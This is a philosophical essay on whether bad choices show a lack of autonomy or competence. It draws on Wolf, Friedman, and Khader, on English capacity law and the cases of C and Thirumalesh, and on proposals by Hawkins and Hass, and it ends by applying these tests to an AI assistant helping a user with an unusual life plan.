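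Even if a person can be free without being able to do wrong, it does not follow that someone who chooses badly is not free. Wolf blames Rose for not grading the papers only because Rose could have graded them, so a bad choice does not by itself settle whether a person is competent.

Even the asymmetry is controversial. Russell contrasts it with a remark by the eighteenth-century philosopher Thomas Reid. An ancient author had said that the Roman statesman Cato was good because he could not be otherwise, and Reid thought that, if this were literally true, it would praise Cato's constitution and not Cato. Fischer and Ravizza accept Wolf's claim about praise but dispute her claim about blame. In their example, Joe has decided to push a child off a pier. Max, who also wants the child dead, has secretly put a device in Joe's brain that will force him to go through with it if he wavers. Joe never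 wavers, so the device does nothing. He could not have done otherwise, but he still seems blameworthy.

If Fischer and Ravizza are right, it is even harder to infer incompetence from a bad choice. A critic of Ruth would have to show both that she could not have chosen better and that whatever prevented her from doing so also caused her choice. Fischer and Ravizza concede that a narrower asymmetry may hold when the factor that makes an action inevitable also causes it.

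In *Alternative possibilities and asymmetry*, Mayr (2019) defends another restricted version. He argues that moral norms sometimes forbid people even to treat certain actions as genuine options, so a good person may be praiseworthy although she could not have acted otherwise. Wolf's swimmer illustrates this, since she should not even consider leaving the child to drown. Prudential reasons seldom work this way. Even if Ruth ought to stay ashore, she does nothing wrong by considering the boat. Mayr's defence of the asymmetry therefore offers little help with private choices, where the success reading needs support.

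Wolf also argues that the power to act against Reason is, as she wrote in her 1990 book, "a very strange ability to want". If she is right, one might ask why anybody should protect that power, since blocking Ruth's purchase would only take away a chance to do something she has too little reason to do. Fischer and Ravizza report that Wolf even suggested that in extreme cases, such as self-destructiveness, the ability to act against Reason may indicate a form of insanity.

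But Wolf was objecting to a power to choose on no basis when a basis is available. Ruth has reasons for living on the boat, though she overestimates them, so she does not want to act against everything she has reason to do. Wolf's argument is also about a power within the person, whereas interference comes from other people. Someone who could never be tempted to act irrationally would lose nothing by it, but Ruth would lose a good deal if her relatives could veto whatever they judged irrational, because they might be wrong and she would no longer run her own life. Wolf's suggestion about self-destructiveness is more relevant, since it concerns harm to oneself, but it covers only extreme cases and raises insanity only as a possibility. A terrible choice could still be a reason to look for an impairment, and the philosopher Jennifer Hawkins has proposed a medical test that takes both the choice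 and the impairment into account.

There is also a practical argument for judging by results. If Ruth's brother has wasted every sum he ever received, his family will reasonably doubt that he can manage money, however well he talks about budgets. Wallace's defence of general abilities, which Russell describes, relies on a similar thought. It is fair to expect a professional athlete to catch an easy ball, even on the day he drops it. We know he has the ability because he has caught so many others, and nobody would expect the same of a man who had dropped every ball.

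This argument supports the track-record version, but only as a way of gathering evidence about competence. The brother may be unable to manage money, or he may be able to but not care. Someone may also have an ability they have never needed to use, such as a widow whose husband paid all the bills. A single unusual choice is also not much of a record. Ruth is going to sea for the first time, so an observer can learn a lot from her past about how she handles money and health, but almost nothing about how she judges life on a boat.

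### Self-rule and right-rule

Many philosophers think a theory of autonomy has to distinguish self-rule from "right-rule", or being governed by what is right. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one attraction of formal views is that they allow an autonomous person to choose what is immoral or bad for her. The success reading faces the objection that it does not distinguish self-rule from right-rule. If Ruth governs herself only when she chooses correctly, it is hard to see what she contributes beyond getting the right answer. Not every theory that refers to real reasons faces this objection. Benson, for example, wrote that competent people "can choose what is unreasonable or wrong", because competence falls short of perfect perception of value.

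This reading also seems to imply that no mistake is ever a person's own. When Ruth is cold and short of money in her second winter aboard, she may regret what she did, apologize to her sister for ignoring her advice and decide to be more careful next time. All of this assumes that the decision was hers. Nobody else made it, and nobody tricked or forced her.

Supporters of the success reading have a partial reply. Russell notes that Watson distinguishes two kinds of responsibility. An action is attributable to a person when it expresses what she is like, and she is accountable for it when she deserves praise or blame for it in Wolf's deep sense. Watson thinks that people like JoJo can be responsible in the first sense. Similarly, a supporter could say that the mistake was Ruth's because it expressed her character, but that she had no right to make it. This explains the regret and the apology,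 but the supporter must still explain why a decision can be Ruth's even though she had no right to make it.

This problem affects the three versions to different degrees. The first allows no autonomous mistakes, the second allows occasional ones, and the third allows mistakes about facts. But on the third version, a person's deepest mistakes, such as wasting a career on the wrong pursuit, are never autonomous. These are the mistakes people tend to regard as most their own and least want others to correct.

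Marilyn Friedman, another defender of a formal view, objects to how demanding theories would lead people to treat one another. She writes that such a theory will prompt people to "regard a greater number of others as failures at personhood" (quoted in Daventry 2020, *Respecting the Oppressed in the Personal Autonomy Debate*). She adds that Western cultures have usually associated autonomy with a few successful white men, and that a stricter ideal could again exclude almost everyone else. On Friedman's account, a woman who stays with an abusive husband because of religious norms may be autonomous if those norms reflect what she really cares about. Friedman still thinks this woman is less autonomous than someone who rejects such norms altogether, so the content of a person's values can lower her degree of autonomy without taking her below the threshold.

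Daventry replies that the charge of disrespect does not show that a demanding theory is false. Denying the autonomy of someone who has it would be disrespectful, but the dispute is about whether the person has it. So before anyone knows what autonomy is, critics must identify people whom it would be disrespectful to call nonautonomous, and Daventry finds no good explanation of why it would be disrespectful. She points out that philosophers call people immoral or unfree without disrespecting them, and that they choose a definition of morality for its plausibility, not its politeness.

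This is a good answer for someone choosing between definitions, but it is less helpful for someone deciding whether to stop Ruth, because Friedman's worry then concerns an action and not only a description. Daventry recognizes the difference. She considers whether denying a person's autonomy authorizes paternalism, and argues that we have too little reason to think demanding theories fail to give people the consideration they are due. Her defence works best if a finding of incompetence does not by itself permit anyone to interfere. In debates about paternalism, however, people usually ask whether someone is competent because they think competence determines whether they may interfere.

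In *The Feminist Case Against Relational Autonomy*, Khader (2020) criticizes a group of theories that make decent social conditions part of what autonomy is. She argues that they imply people living under oppression are suitable objects of paternalism, which is a reason for caution even if nobody feels insulted. Stoljar's argument about false norms is different because it concerns the women's beliefs, not their circumstances. Lee's remedy, which counts social position towards autonomy, is closer to the theories Khader criticizes, although Lee thinks her account avoids some of the feminist concerns about judging the oppressed.

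Khader's first reason is that overriding oppressed people can strengthen the systems that oppress them. Restrictions on beauty practices might reduce sexism but take away one way women with disabilities resist the idea that they have no sexuality. The restrictions might also reinforce the belief that women cannot judge their own interests. Overriding people can also make them worse off. Khader mentions a community where women veil partly because they depend on income from a shrine, which attracts visitors because the women look pure. Outsiders who ignore these women's objections lose information about what would help the women. Khader concludes that an apparent mistake is often a correct judgement about consequences that outsiders cannot easily see.

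A supporter of the success reading could agree with all of this. If the women who veil are right about their interests, they have chosen well and are competent, and the person who wanted to stop them was wrong about what is good. This is consistent, but it doesn't help that person at the time, when he is sure that they have chosen badly. He could also take Khader's reasons as grounds for leaving alone people he considers incompetent. But then judging them incompetent no longer settles whether to defer to them, which was the reason for asking whether they were competent.

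### How many lives are good

The more good options a person has, the less the success reading would change. Suppose Ruth has ten realistic ways of spending the next twenty years, one of which is the boat. If seven are good, the boat fails only if it is among the other three. If only the best option will do, nine of the ten fail, probably including staying in her job. By that standard, an accountant who would have had a better life as a gardener has also chosen wrongly, but people rarely ask accountants to justify their careers. In practice, a demanding standard would mostly affect people whose choices attract attention.

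Wolf's Normative Pluralism puts her closer to the generous end. According to Fischer and Ravizza, she held that Reason leaves some values open even after accounting for the conventions of a person's community and the details of her situation. Several lives may therefore be right for Ruth herself, which goes further than the familiar point that different lives suit different people. Wolf suggested something similar in 1980 when, Allen reports, she described decisions in which a person has more good reasons than she needs and opposite courses of action have equal support. On this view, a responsible person must be able to recognize that more than one choice may be right. So an observer who is certain that only the secure job could be right may be the one who has failed to appreciate the reasons.

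Some options may not even be comparable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* discusses Joseph Raz's example of someone choosing between a career in law and one in music. Ruth Chang calls two options "incomparable" when no statement about how they compare, such as that one is better than the other, is true. If life afloat and life ashore are incomparable for Ruth, then neither is best, and her choice cannot track the best option as Nozick's conditions require. A success theorist could ask at most that she avoid options that are clearly worse than another available to her.

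*Moral Pluralism and Value Conflicts* criticizes the idea, which Wolf accepts, that more than one option can be right. It defends a "limited pluralism", on which many things are good but only one option is right. On this view, the boat and the job could both offer Ruth something valuable, but only one would be the right choice. The argument is about morality, and it is less plausible for choices that mainly affect the person who makes them. Someone who takes up the cello instead of the piano, for example, usually hasn't made a mistake.

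Wolf's pluralism also has limits, since some choices are bad for everyone and it does not protect people who make them. It is also doubtful that pluralism alone can justify freedom. The political theorist William Galston argues that, because values are incommensurable, a free society should by default let people choose among different ways of life. *Value pluralism does not support liberalism* rejects this argument, holding that incommensurability is not a reason for toleration.

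Ruth's case shows why it might not be. Suppose that the boat and the flat are equally good for her and that her brother secretly blocks the sale. She still has a good life, so he has not made her choose something bad or deprived her of something better. If he has wronged her, it is because the decision was hers to make. A supporter of the success reading can accept this, but must then explain why she could not make the same complaint if the boat were a mistake.

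## How medicine and law test decision-making capacity

Doctors are often in the position of Ruth's brother. A patient refuses treatment that would probably save her life, nearly everyone around her thinks she is making a mistake, and the hospital must determine whether the decision is hers. In medicine and law, that depends on her decision-making capacity, the standard for whether a person may make a particular decision herself. If she has capacity, her refusal stands; otherwise, someone else decides for her. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision-Making Capacity* points out, an assessor can fail her by leaving the choice to her when she cannot make it or by taking it from her when she can.

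The standard for decision-making capacity grew out of the practice of informed consent, not a theory of autonomy. That practice arose in the second half of the twentieth century in response to the paternalism of doctors and researchers. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, theories of autonomy are too abstract to turn into clinical tests and would disqualify too many decisions. Whether a competent medical decision is always autonomous therefore remains an open question. Courts and clinics have still had to choose between something like the capacity reading and something like the success reading, often with a patient's life at stake.

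### The four abilities

Paul Appelbaum, Thomas Grisso and their colleagues developed the dominant test, the four-abilities model. Hawkins (2023), in *Affect, Values and Problems Assessing Decision-Making Capacity*, explains what assessors look for:

- **Choice:** the patient can reach a decision and communicate it, which some stroke patients cannot do even though they follow everything.
- **Understanding:** she grasps the relevant facts. The assessor explains them, asks her to repeat them in her own words and checks that she can draw obvious conclusions.
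- **Appreciation:** she believes that the facts are true of her. A man with psychosis in intensive care may grasp that his doctors think he is gravely ill, yet believe that he is fine and that they are not really doctors. He lacks appreciation because his disbelief comes from a delusion. Disbelief on religious grounds would not count against him.
- **Reasoning:** she can consider several outcomes and see what they mean for her own values and concerns.

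Clinicians can measure these abilities with the MacArthur Competence Assessment Tool for Treatment (MacCAT-T). The required level is low, and Hawkins remarks that many philosophers would hardly recognize the last item as a reasoning requirement.

Like the capacity reading, the model does not require the patient to make a particular choice. But the assessor checks only whether she understands the facts and can relate them to what she already cares about, not whether she could recognize a reason that her present values leave out. In that respect the model is closer to a formal view of autonomy than to Wolf's theory, and its hardest cases involve patients whose values are the problem.

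### The rule on unwise decisions

English law uses a similar test. Under section 3 of the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, a person is unable to make a decision if she cannot understand the relevant information, retain it, use or weigh it in deciding, or communicate her decision. The relevant information includes the reasonably foreseeable consequences of each option. The *Mental Capacity Act 2005 Explanatory Notes* call this a "functional" test because it concerns the decision-making process.

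A person lacks capacity only if this inability results from an impairment or disturbance of the mind or brain, which can be temporary. Assessors must presume that an adult has capacity, and anyone who claims otherwise must prove it on the balance of probabilities. Assessors must judge her capacity to make a particular decision at a particular time, after taking all practicable steps to help her make it. They may not treat her as unable to decide "merely because" she makes an unwise decision.

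An assessor plainly may not infer incapacity from an unwise choice alone, which rules out the simplest version of the success reading. But the word "merely" leaves unclear whether the assessor may give the choice some weight alongside other evidence. Judges have generally taken the stricter view. MacDonald (2015), in *Kings College Hospital NHS Foundation Trust v. C and V*, quoted another judge's warning not "to allow the tail of welfare to wag the dog of capacity" and held that the outcome of a decision is irrelevant to capacity.

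### C's refusal of dialysis

MacDonald decided the case of a fifty-year-old woman whom the court called C. Her daughter said that C had always based her choices on looks, money and what C called her "sparkly" lifestyle. After doctors found breast cancer in December 2014, C refused a medicine because "it made her fat", and nobody seems to have questioned her capacity then. In August 2015 a long relationship ended, and she lost her business, home and financial security. The next month she tried to kill herself with a paracetamol overdose, which damaged her liver and kidneys.

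C then needed dialysis for four hours three times a week. Her liver consultant put the chance that her kidneys would recover at 85 to 95 per cent, but he thought it would fall below 20 per cent if they had not recovered within three months. Without dialysis she would probably die within five to ten days. She refused dialysis. The hospital asked the Court of Protection, which decides disputes about capacity, to declare that she lacked capacity and to authorize treatment under restraint. For each session, doctors would have had to sedate her until she was practically unconscious.

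The hospital's case rested on more than the unwisdom of C's refusal. One psychiatrist testified that her thinking was rigid, black-and-white and catastrophic, so that she could not weigh the chance of recovery. She seemed convinced that she would need dialysis for ever. Another psychiatric witness and C's family thought she had capacity. On 13 November 2015 MacDonald found, "on balance", that she had capacity, and he dismissed the hospital's application. C died on 28 November.

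Pickering, Newton-Howes and Young (2022), in *Harmful Choices, the Case of C, and Decision-Making Competence*, quote the main steps of the judge's reasoning. The medical records showed that C's doctors had not always been reassuring about her kidneys, so he thought her fears "cannot be considered irrational". He also noted that in late September, after her father and a friend had talked to her for an hour about her condition and her chances, she had changed her mind and accepted treatment. A relative testified that the refusal was thought through and in keeping with C's unusual values. The judge accepted that many people would be alarmed, or even horrified, that someone preferred death to growing old with less money and less sparkle, but he did not regard this as evidence of incapacity.

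These pieces of evidence support different theories. A formal theorist would want to know that C's refusal fitted her lifelong values, but this does not show that she could have seen anything wrong with them. Her change of mind in September is better evidence for the capacity reading, because it shows that she could take in reasons for treatment and act on them, at least six weeks before the hearing. The judge did not have to decide whether her life would have been good if she had accepted dialysis.

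### Patients who disbelieve their doctors

Unlike C, who accepted that she would die without dialysis, Sudiksha Thirumalesh did not believe what her doctors told her. She was nineteen and had a rare degenerative mitochondrial disorder with no known cure, according to Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Belief and mental capacity*. Her doctors recommended palliative care. She rejected their prognosis and wanted to explore experimental treatment abroad, according to ICLR's *University Hospitals Birmingham NHS Foundation Trust v Thirumalesh (decd) and others* (2024), a law report. In July 2023 the hospital went to court. The experts all thought she had capacity, but the trial judge found that she lacked it because she did not believe her doctors. She died of a cardiac arrest that September. The Court of Appeal still heard her family's appeal because of its wider significance.

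In July 2024 the Court of Appeal set aside the original declaration and found that Thirumalesh had had capacity. According to Mental Health Law Online's *Hemachandran v Thirumalesh*, the court found that the trial judge had wrongly treated the absence of belief as decisive and had not given sufficient reasons for disagreeing with the experts. The Act has no separate requirement of belief. If doctors agree about the consequences of treatment and their view can be objectively verified, a patient's disbelief "may, but not inevitably will" (quoted in Wheeler, *Testing mental capacity*) mean that she cannot understand, use or weigh the information, but the court has to establish that she cannot.

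The trial judge had in effect applied a success test to belief, requiring a patient to reach the right view of the facts. The Court of Appeal returned to testing ability. Practical Ethics' *Court rules that patients have a right to disbelieve doctors* (2024) defends the result partly by arguing that Thirumalesh's beliefs expressed her autonomy because they came from her desire to survive. This argument is weaker than the court's, since a desperate wish can also stop someone from seeing the evidence. It is better to ask whether she could have changed her mind if the evidence had been put to her well, and a mistaken belief alone does not show whether she could.

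The 2024 ruling also affects a dispute about how far English and American law differ. Pickering and colleagues accept an argument that the difference is largely one of wording, because the American requirement of appreciation corresponds roughly to understanding and weighing information in the Act. The ruling makes this less clear, since appreciation ordinarily requires belief and the Act does not. The two tests may still give the same results in practice if American assessors count disbelief against a patient only when it comes from something like a delusion. In 2025 the English Court of Protection decided *CT v London Borough of Lambeth*, which Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Capacity, insight and professional cultures* (2025) calls in many ways the companion to Thirumalesh's case.

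### A higher bar for riskier choices

Many doctors and judges think that a patient should need more decision-making capacity to refuse dialysis than to choose between two similar antibiotics. This is the sliding scale of medical ethics, on which a more dangerous choice requires better judgement. Christman feared a different scale, on which people with better judgement would have stronger rights. In *Re T*, a 1992 case about refusing treatment, an English court said, "The more serious the decision, the greater the capacity required." The same ruling, as MacDonald quotes it, gives a patient without mental incapacity an "absolute right" to refuse, even for irrational reasons or for no reason.

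Berens and Kim (2022), in *Should Assessments of Decision-Making Capacity Be Risk-Sensitive?*, reviewed 41 publications that argued for or against the sliding scale. Of these, 22 supported requiring more ability when the risk is higher, 12 supported keeping the required ability fixed and asking only for stronger evidence that the patient has it, and 7 accepted neither idea. Berens and Kim caution that sorting the publications this way required judgement.

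Suppose competence requires six points out of ten on some measure of ability. If the required score rises with risk, a patient who scores seven may choose her antibiotic but needs eight to refuse dialysis. If the required score stays at six and only the evidence must be stronger, her doctors must be surer of her score before they let her refuse dialysis, but she may refuse if they are certain she scores seven. The evidence version is closer to the capacity reading, because the risk of a choice does not change what counts as competence. It fits the Act less well, because an assessor must presume capacity and prove its absence on the balance of probabilities, whatever the stakes.

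Berens and Kim found that most defences of a level that rises with risk rest on its intuitive appeal and practical merits. Critics object that it is paternalistic and that, oddly, the same patient with the same information might be competent to accept dialysis but incompetent to refuse it. Supporters have answered in several ways, and one natural explanation is that dangerous choices are harder, as Ruth's pension is harder to judge than a rotten hull. But the philosopher Tom Buller observed that risk and difficulty differ. A choice between life and death can be very simple to understand, while a choice between two safe investments can be very complicated. If the ability required depends on how difficult a choice is, danger alone is no reason to require more ability.

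### Harm as a prompt and harm as a reason

Everyone in this debate agrees that a dangerous choice may lead a doctor to check a patient's capacity. If harm is only a prompt for the assessment, the doctor must then judge her thinking on its own merits. He could test himself by asking whether he would call the same thinking incompetent if she had agreed to treatment. If he may answer no and still find her incompetent because of what she has chosen, harm is also one of his reasons for the finding.

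Pickering and colleagues think that harm sometimes has to be a reason. They do not hold that a harmful choice is incompetent by definition, because then anyone who wanted to stop a choice could simply label it incompetent. They set three conditions:

- The choice would seriously harm the person.
- She had a reasonable alternative.
- An unusual way of thinking, which departs from the normal standards for making decisions, explains why she chose as she did.

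If all three hold, the harm can change the judgement of her thinking from unusual to incompetent. They add that some patients are so impaired that nobody needs to consider harm.

Pickering and colleagues argue mainly by comparing C with the climate activist Greta Thunberg. Thunberg has said that she sees things in black and white, and she insists that one is either sustainable or not. They think her reasoning is rigid, black-and-white and catastrophic, like C's, yet she is plainly competent to devote her life to activism. They conclude that this style of thinking cannot be what makes C incompetent, and that the difference is the harm of C's decision.

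The comparison shows that a style of thinking is poor evidence of incapacity, but it does not show that harm must be the test instead. Someone who holds the capacity reading would ask how each person would respond to different facts. If a person sees a problem in stark terms because the evidence is stark, and would soften her view if the evidence changed, her stark thinking is not a defect. If she would refuse dialysis however good the prognosis, and could not take the prognosis in, she may be unable to decide. Two people who think in the same style can differ in this way, regardless of how much harm their choices would do.

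Pickering and colleagues also argue that the judge let C's welfare influence his assessment of her capacity, despite his own principles. He called her fears rational because her doctors had sometimes been pessimistic, which suggests to them that he might have decided differently had dialysis been more clearly beneficial. A simpler explanation is that he was responding to the hospital's claim that C ignored good news about her kidneys, by pointing out that the news had been mixed. Her doctors' statements were therefore evidence of whether she could use information, and he could consider them without weighing the harm of dying.

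In a published reply, *The Nature of Harm*, Schantz and Fox apply several theories of harm to C and get conflicting answers. On Joel Feinberg's theory, a person is harmed if she ends up worse off than she would otherwise have been, so refusing dialysis arguably harmed C. On Seana Shiffrin's theory, harm is a mismatch between a person's state and her will, so C was not harmed, because she got what she willed. On James Woodward's theory, harm involves violating a right or an obligation. Forcing dialysis on C might violate her right to decide, while letting her die might breach her doctors' duty of care, so every option would harm her and count against her competence.

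A doctor can know that a broken leg is bad for a patient without a complete theory of harm. But theories of harm disagree about C because she did not want to live on the terms available, and an assessor would most need an answer in a case like hers. Another reply, *Against Over-Protectionism*, accepts in its subtitle that riskier decisions call for clearer evidence of capacity but denies that they call for stricter criteria.

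Pickering and colleagues also defend some paternalism by pointing to seat-belt laws and to how doctors decide which treatments to offer. But limiting a patient's options is easier to justify than forcing one of them on the patient. Their proposal lies between the two readings but nearer to the success reading, because two people who reason in the same way can differ in competence if only one of them chooses badly.

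### Terence and Donna

Hawkins agrees that the four abilities are insufficient, and she argues from two cases. One is Terence, who was diagnosed with anorexia nervosa two years ago. He is dangerously thin, and he says he knows he is ill and may die but would rather die than gain weight. He passes the MacCAT-T, refuses medical feeding and dies a few weeks later. He has all four abilities, since he understands his situation, believes the facts and chooses in line with what he wants most.

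Hawkins based Terence loosely on patients in a small 2006 study by Tan and colleagues, who used the MacCAT-T to assess the capacity of people with anorexia. Every patient counted as competent on the test, though two clearly lacked appreciation. The others seemed to have insight into their illness and were simply unwilling to gain weight, and one said that death was preferable. The study shows that such patients exist but not how common they are, which Hawkins concedes is hard to tell. The two who lacked appreciation are weaker evidence against the model, because an assessor who applied it strictly could have found them incompetent.

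In a case Hawkins adapted from one described by Jodi Halpern, Donna is an artist in her fifties with diabetes. She lost one leg some years ago, became depressed and recovered fully. She prepares calmly to lose the other, but straight after the operation she refuses routine antibiotics and all other treatment except comfort care. A psychiatrist discovers that her husband has just told her he is leaving. She passes the capacity assessment, develops an infection and dies. Hawkins accepts Halpern's explanation that extreme emotion can give a person false beliefs about her future that no evidence will change while the emotion lasts. Donna's refusal still makes sense given what she wants at the moment, which is not to face her grief.

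Assessors let both patients die because they accept constraints that Hawkins thinks were adopted for good reasons. Value neutrality bars them from finding someone incompetent simply because of what she values or chooses. They also must not do so simply because of a diagnosis, and they have to count most adults as competent most of the time. Terence's wish to be thin at any cost is an unusual value, and Donna's grief is the kind of emotion that affects many sound decisions.

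The capacity reading might handle Donna's case while keeping all of these constraints. If she could not take in anything her friends or doctors told her about life after a divorce, then she cannot, for now, recognize the reasons that bear on her refusal, and the remedy could be to give her the antibiotics until the shock passes. Terence's case is harder because he sees that he may die but gives this too little weight. To say that he cannot recognize how strong this reason is, an assessor has to decide that it is stronger than his reason to stay thin. Hardly anyone would dispute that, but it is a judgement about his values, the kind of judgement the four-abilities model was designed to avoid.

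### Tracking one's own interests

Hawkins instead redefines capacity as the ability to track one's own interests at least as well as most people can. This standard is modest. If nine adults in ten can look after themselves to a certain degree, that degree is enough, even for the one who does worse than the other eight. If a person had to do better than most others, about half of all adults would fail, which Hawkins does not intend. Someone who meets the standard may still decide against her own interests, for instance to spare her family expense.

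To apply the definition, she keeps the four abilities as necessary conditions and adds two requirements. Together they make a patient who has all four abilities incompetent to make a particular decision:

- There is good evidence that she is making a serious prudential mistake now.
- She is known to have a condition that is known to make such mistakes more likely than usual.

A mistake is serious if it is irrevocable and much worse for the person than another option easily available to her. Assessors would judge what is worse for her by her happiness, her engagement with the people and projects she cares about, and her suffering, all from her own point of view as she would come to see things over time. Several trained people would have to agree, and if they could not, she would keep the right to decide. Hawkins presents this as an idea to develop, not one for hospitals to adopt at once.

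Terence and Donna probably meet both requirements. Terence's chance of full recovery with treatment is still high, and people with his illness are known for holding rigid values. Donna has her art and her friends, and she has recovered from despair before. Hawkins would not override everyone with anorexia. Many people who have had severe anorexia for years are unlikely to recover and have a poor quality of life. Refusing treatment is not clearly a mistake for them, so they should count as competent.

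This proposal combines the two readings. It treats capacity as an ability, as the capacity reading does, but accepts a judgement that the patient is choosing badly as part of the evidence that she lacks it. The condition requirement is meant to prevent that judgement from being sufficient by itself. C's critics might call her refusal a terrible mistake, but they could not conclude that she lacked capacity unless she belonged to a clinical group known for such mistakes. Hawkins objects to Pickering and colleagues that an appeal to harm needs a limit and a justification for that limit. They do set a limit by requiring an unusual way of thinking, but they do not require anyone to show that this way of thinking usually leads people into mistakes.

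The requirement has its own weakness because it judges a patient partly by the record of other people. Even if most people in Donna's state misjudge their futures, she may be one of those who don't. An assessor cannot tell which she is from evidence about the group, so he has to rely on his own view of whether she is making a mistake. Researchers would also have to establish which groups make more prudential mistakes than usual, and they could not simply count deaths, since death is not always the worse option.

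Toomey, Lewis and colleagues (2024), in *The True Self and Decision-Making Capacity*, offer a friendly reinterpretation of the cases, suggesting that Terence and Donna seem incompetent because their decisions don't reflect who they really are. In the researchers' survey, most participants would have followed the medical treatment preference of a character with serious cognitive decline, although the character would fail most capacity tests. These participants also tended to think that the character was still their true self. If capacity depends on whether a decision reflects the true self, Hawkins has to explain why the four abilities should be necessary at all.

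Toomey and colleagues grant that the participants may be wrong. Relying on the idea of a true self is also risky, since people may treat whichever self makes choices they approve of as the true one. Terence could then fail the test for the same reason as before, that others cannot accept what he wants.

Largent's reply, *Capacity, Disability, and Hedonic Adaptation*, describes the case of Dax Cowart, who suffered burns to 65 per cent of his body in 1973. A psychiatrist found that he had capacity, but his doctors treated him against his will for months. He later called that time "pure hell". He also became a lawyer and married, suffered from depression and attempted suicide. Hawkins proposes that assessors predict how a patient will come to see his life. In 1973 they would have had to predict all of this, and even with hindsight it is hard to say which verdict on his capacity it supports.

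### Assessing values openly

In *The values and rules of capacity assessments*, Hass (2022) argues that assessors should stop trying to be neutral about a patient's values. Any procedure exists to promote something, such as autonomy, so an assessor who follows it is already acting on a value. Ignoring the patient's values is also a stance towards them, and she may die as a result. Hass thinks hidden values are worse than open ones because the patient and her family cannot dispute them.

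Hass directs much of his criticism at Scott Kim, who tried to supplement the four abilities without judging what patients value. On Kim's test, a patient lacks the ability to value if a pathology produces her decision and the decision is inconsistent with her other values. Hass describes a patient with lifelong severe depression who refuses treatment for early-stage cancer because she hopes the cancer will free her from the depression. Her despair is consistent with what she has thought for years, so Kim's test cannot identify it. And if someone who has made disastrous choices for decades finally makes a good one in hospital, the inconsistency would count against that decision. This might happen to a person with a lifelong alcohol disorder who at last agrees to treatment.

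Hass would instead require every assessment to include a judgement about the patient's values. He adopts Hawkins's idea of a serious prudential mistake and treats preserving life as the default, so refusing life-saving treatment is presumed to be a mistake. He adds that if symptoms have badly damaged a person's reasoning, she is not autonomous in decisions that we can reasonably infer the symptoms produced. For instance, if a patient in alcohol withdrawal asks to leave hospital because he craves a drink, even though he knows he should stay, respect for his autonomy is not a reason to discharge him.

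Hass is right that no procedure is free of values, but it doesn't follow that assessors must judge the patient's values. The official who counts votes doesn't have to ask whether anyone voted wisely, even though the rule that gives every adult one vote rests on a belief in equality. Hass replies that when a life is at stake, an assessor must decide whether the refusal is a mistake. On the capacity reading, though, the assessor can leave that question open, or think the refusal is a mistake and still find that the patient has the capacity to refuse. Hass's example of alcohol withdrawal doesn't require a judgement about values either, because the patient already agrees that he should stay but has difficulty acting on what he knows.

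Of the three proposals, Hass's is the closest to the success reading. He discusses patients with serious impairments, but unlike Hawkins, he does not set a separate condition that would stop an assessor from relying on a patient's prudential mistake alone, which Hawkins considers ethically problematic. Hass also admits that the default could reasonably be relieving suffering instead of preserving life, and for his depressed patient the two defaults could support opposite decisions.

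### What would happen to C

The three proposals agree, or nearly agree, about Terence, whose illness explains his disastrous choice. They differ over C. Pickering and colleagues regard her as incompetent. On Hass's view, her refusal would presumptively be a mistake because it would end her life, and her recent suicide attempt might strengthen the case for treating her.

Hawkins's requirements give a less certain result. Most of C's doctors expected her kidneys to recover, but an assessor would have to ask whether C herself would have come to value life as an older, poorer and less glamorous woman. Some people adjust to such losses, and her daughter had never known her to express regret about anything. It is also unclear whether C had the kind of condition Hawkins requires. Severe distress after a suicide attempt might qualify, if researchers had shown that it makes people misjudge their interests,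 but C had held her attitude to ageing for decades before the attempt.

When assessors cannot agree about such questions, Hawkins would leave the decision with the patient, as the Act's presumption of capacity does, whereas Hass would start from preserving life. The psychiatrists who testified about C disagreed, so the choice between these approaches could have determined whether doctors sedated her and treated her by force.

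## Applying each test to an adult user's unusual choice

The judge in C's case had her medical records, her family's testimony and evidence from psychiatrists, and he still found only "on balance" that she had capacity. An AI assistant usually has only what the user types. If Ruth asks one to help her plan the move to the boat, it cannot ring her sister or visit the harbour, but it can ask her questions. How it should use her answers depends on which reading of competence it applies.

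### Two procedures

Under the capacity reading, the assistant starts by presuming that Ruth is competent. It looks further only if something prompts it, such as a confused message or a plan that could ruin her and that she could not reverse. The capacity test then has five steps:

1. Ask what draws her to the boat and what she expects to happen, and check that she can explain this in her own words.
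2. Mention a relevant fact that she has left out, preferably one that counts against the plan and that nobody disputes.
3. See whether the fact makes any difference to her thinking.
4. Ask what would make her change her mind.
5. If she seems unable to take the fact in, explain it differently or come back to it later before concluding anything.

Suppose the assistant tells Ruth that resigning now would cost her most of her pension. She might answer that she had no idea, and that she will stay in her job until she qualifies for the full amount. Or she might say that she knows, and explain how she means to live on the rest. Either answer shows that she can use the fact, though only the first changes her plan. If she instead writes that the sea will provide, and repeats it when the assistant asks how she will buy food at eighty, that is some evidence that she cannot judge this part of her plan.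 The evidence is weak, because people also make flippant remarks to software that questions them.

It would be a mistake to fail Ruth because her prediction of how a winter aboard will feel seems naive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that psychologists have found most people to be poor at forecasting their own feelings, so a test that required this skill would disqualify nearly everyone. The fifth step matters for a similar reason, since a patient whose medication makes her drowsy may decide well between doses, and a user who cannot follow an explanation at midnight may follow it the next morning.

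The assistant reaches a verdict on this choice at this time. Hospitals need a yes or no because, in the encyclopedia's words, nobody can "sort of" have authority over a decision. An assistant has no authority over Ruth's decision, since she can resign and buy the boat without its help. Its verdict affects only how it treats her request, so it can respond in ways a hospital can't, such as helping with the boat while mentioning the pension once more.

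In the simplest version of the success test, the assistant works out where Ruth's plan is likely to lead, compares this with her alternatives and passes her if she has enough reason to choose the boat. It may ask her many of the same questions as before, but it uses her answers to assess the choice itself. If she says that she loves solitude, this counts in favour of the boat. If she handles an awkward fact about her pension intelligently but still makes the wrong choice, she fails. In versions that judge her record or her values instead, the assistant would ask about her past decisions or what she cares about most.

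To reach a verdict, the assistant needs a standard for what is good. Charles Culver and Bernard Gert, who think a patient's choice can sometimes show that she is incompetent, proposed asking how "most reasonable people would judge". In the encyclopedia's example of the kind of case they had in mind, a severely depressed patient refuses electroconvulsive therapy out of terror, although she once agreed to it and it helped her. Most reasonable people might well agree about her. They would probably not agree about someone who stops dialysis after many years because she finds her life unbearable, and according to the encyclopedia, it is doubtful that any standard of this kind would protect her. The standard is also easy to misapply to Ruth. Most reasonable people would not live on a small boat, but the assistant would have to answer a harder question, whether they would think it unreasonable for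 her to do so.

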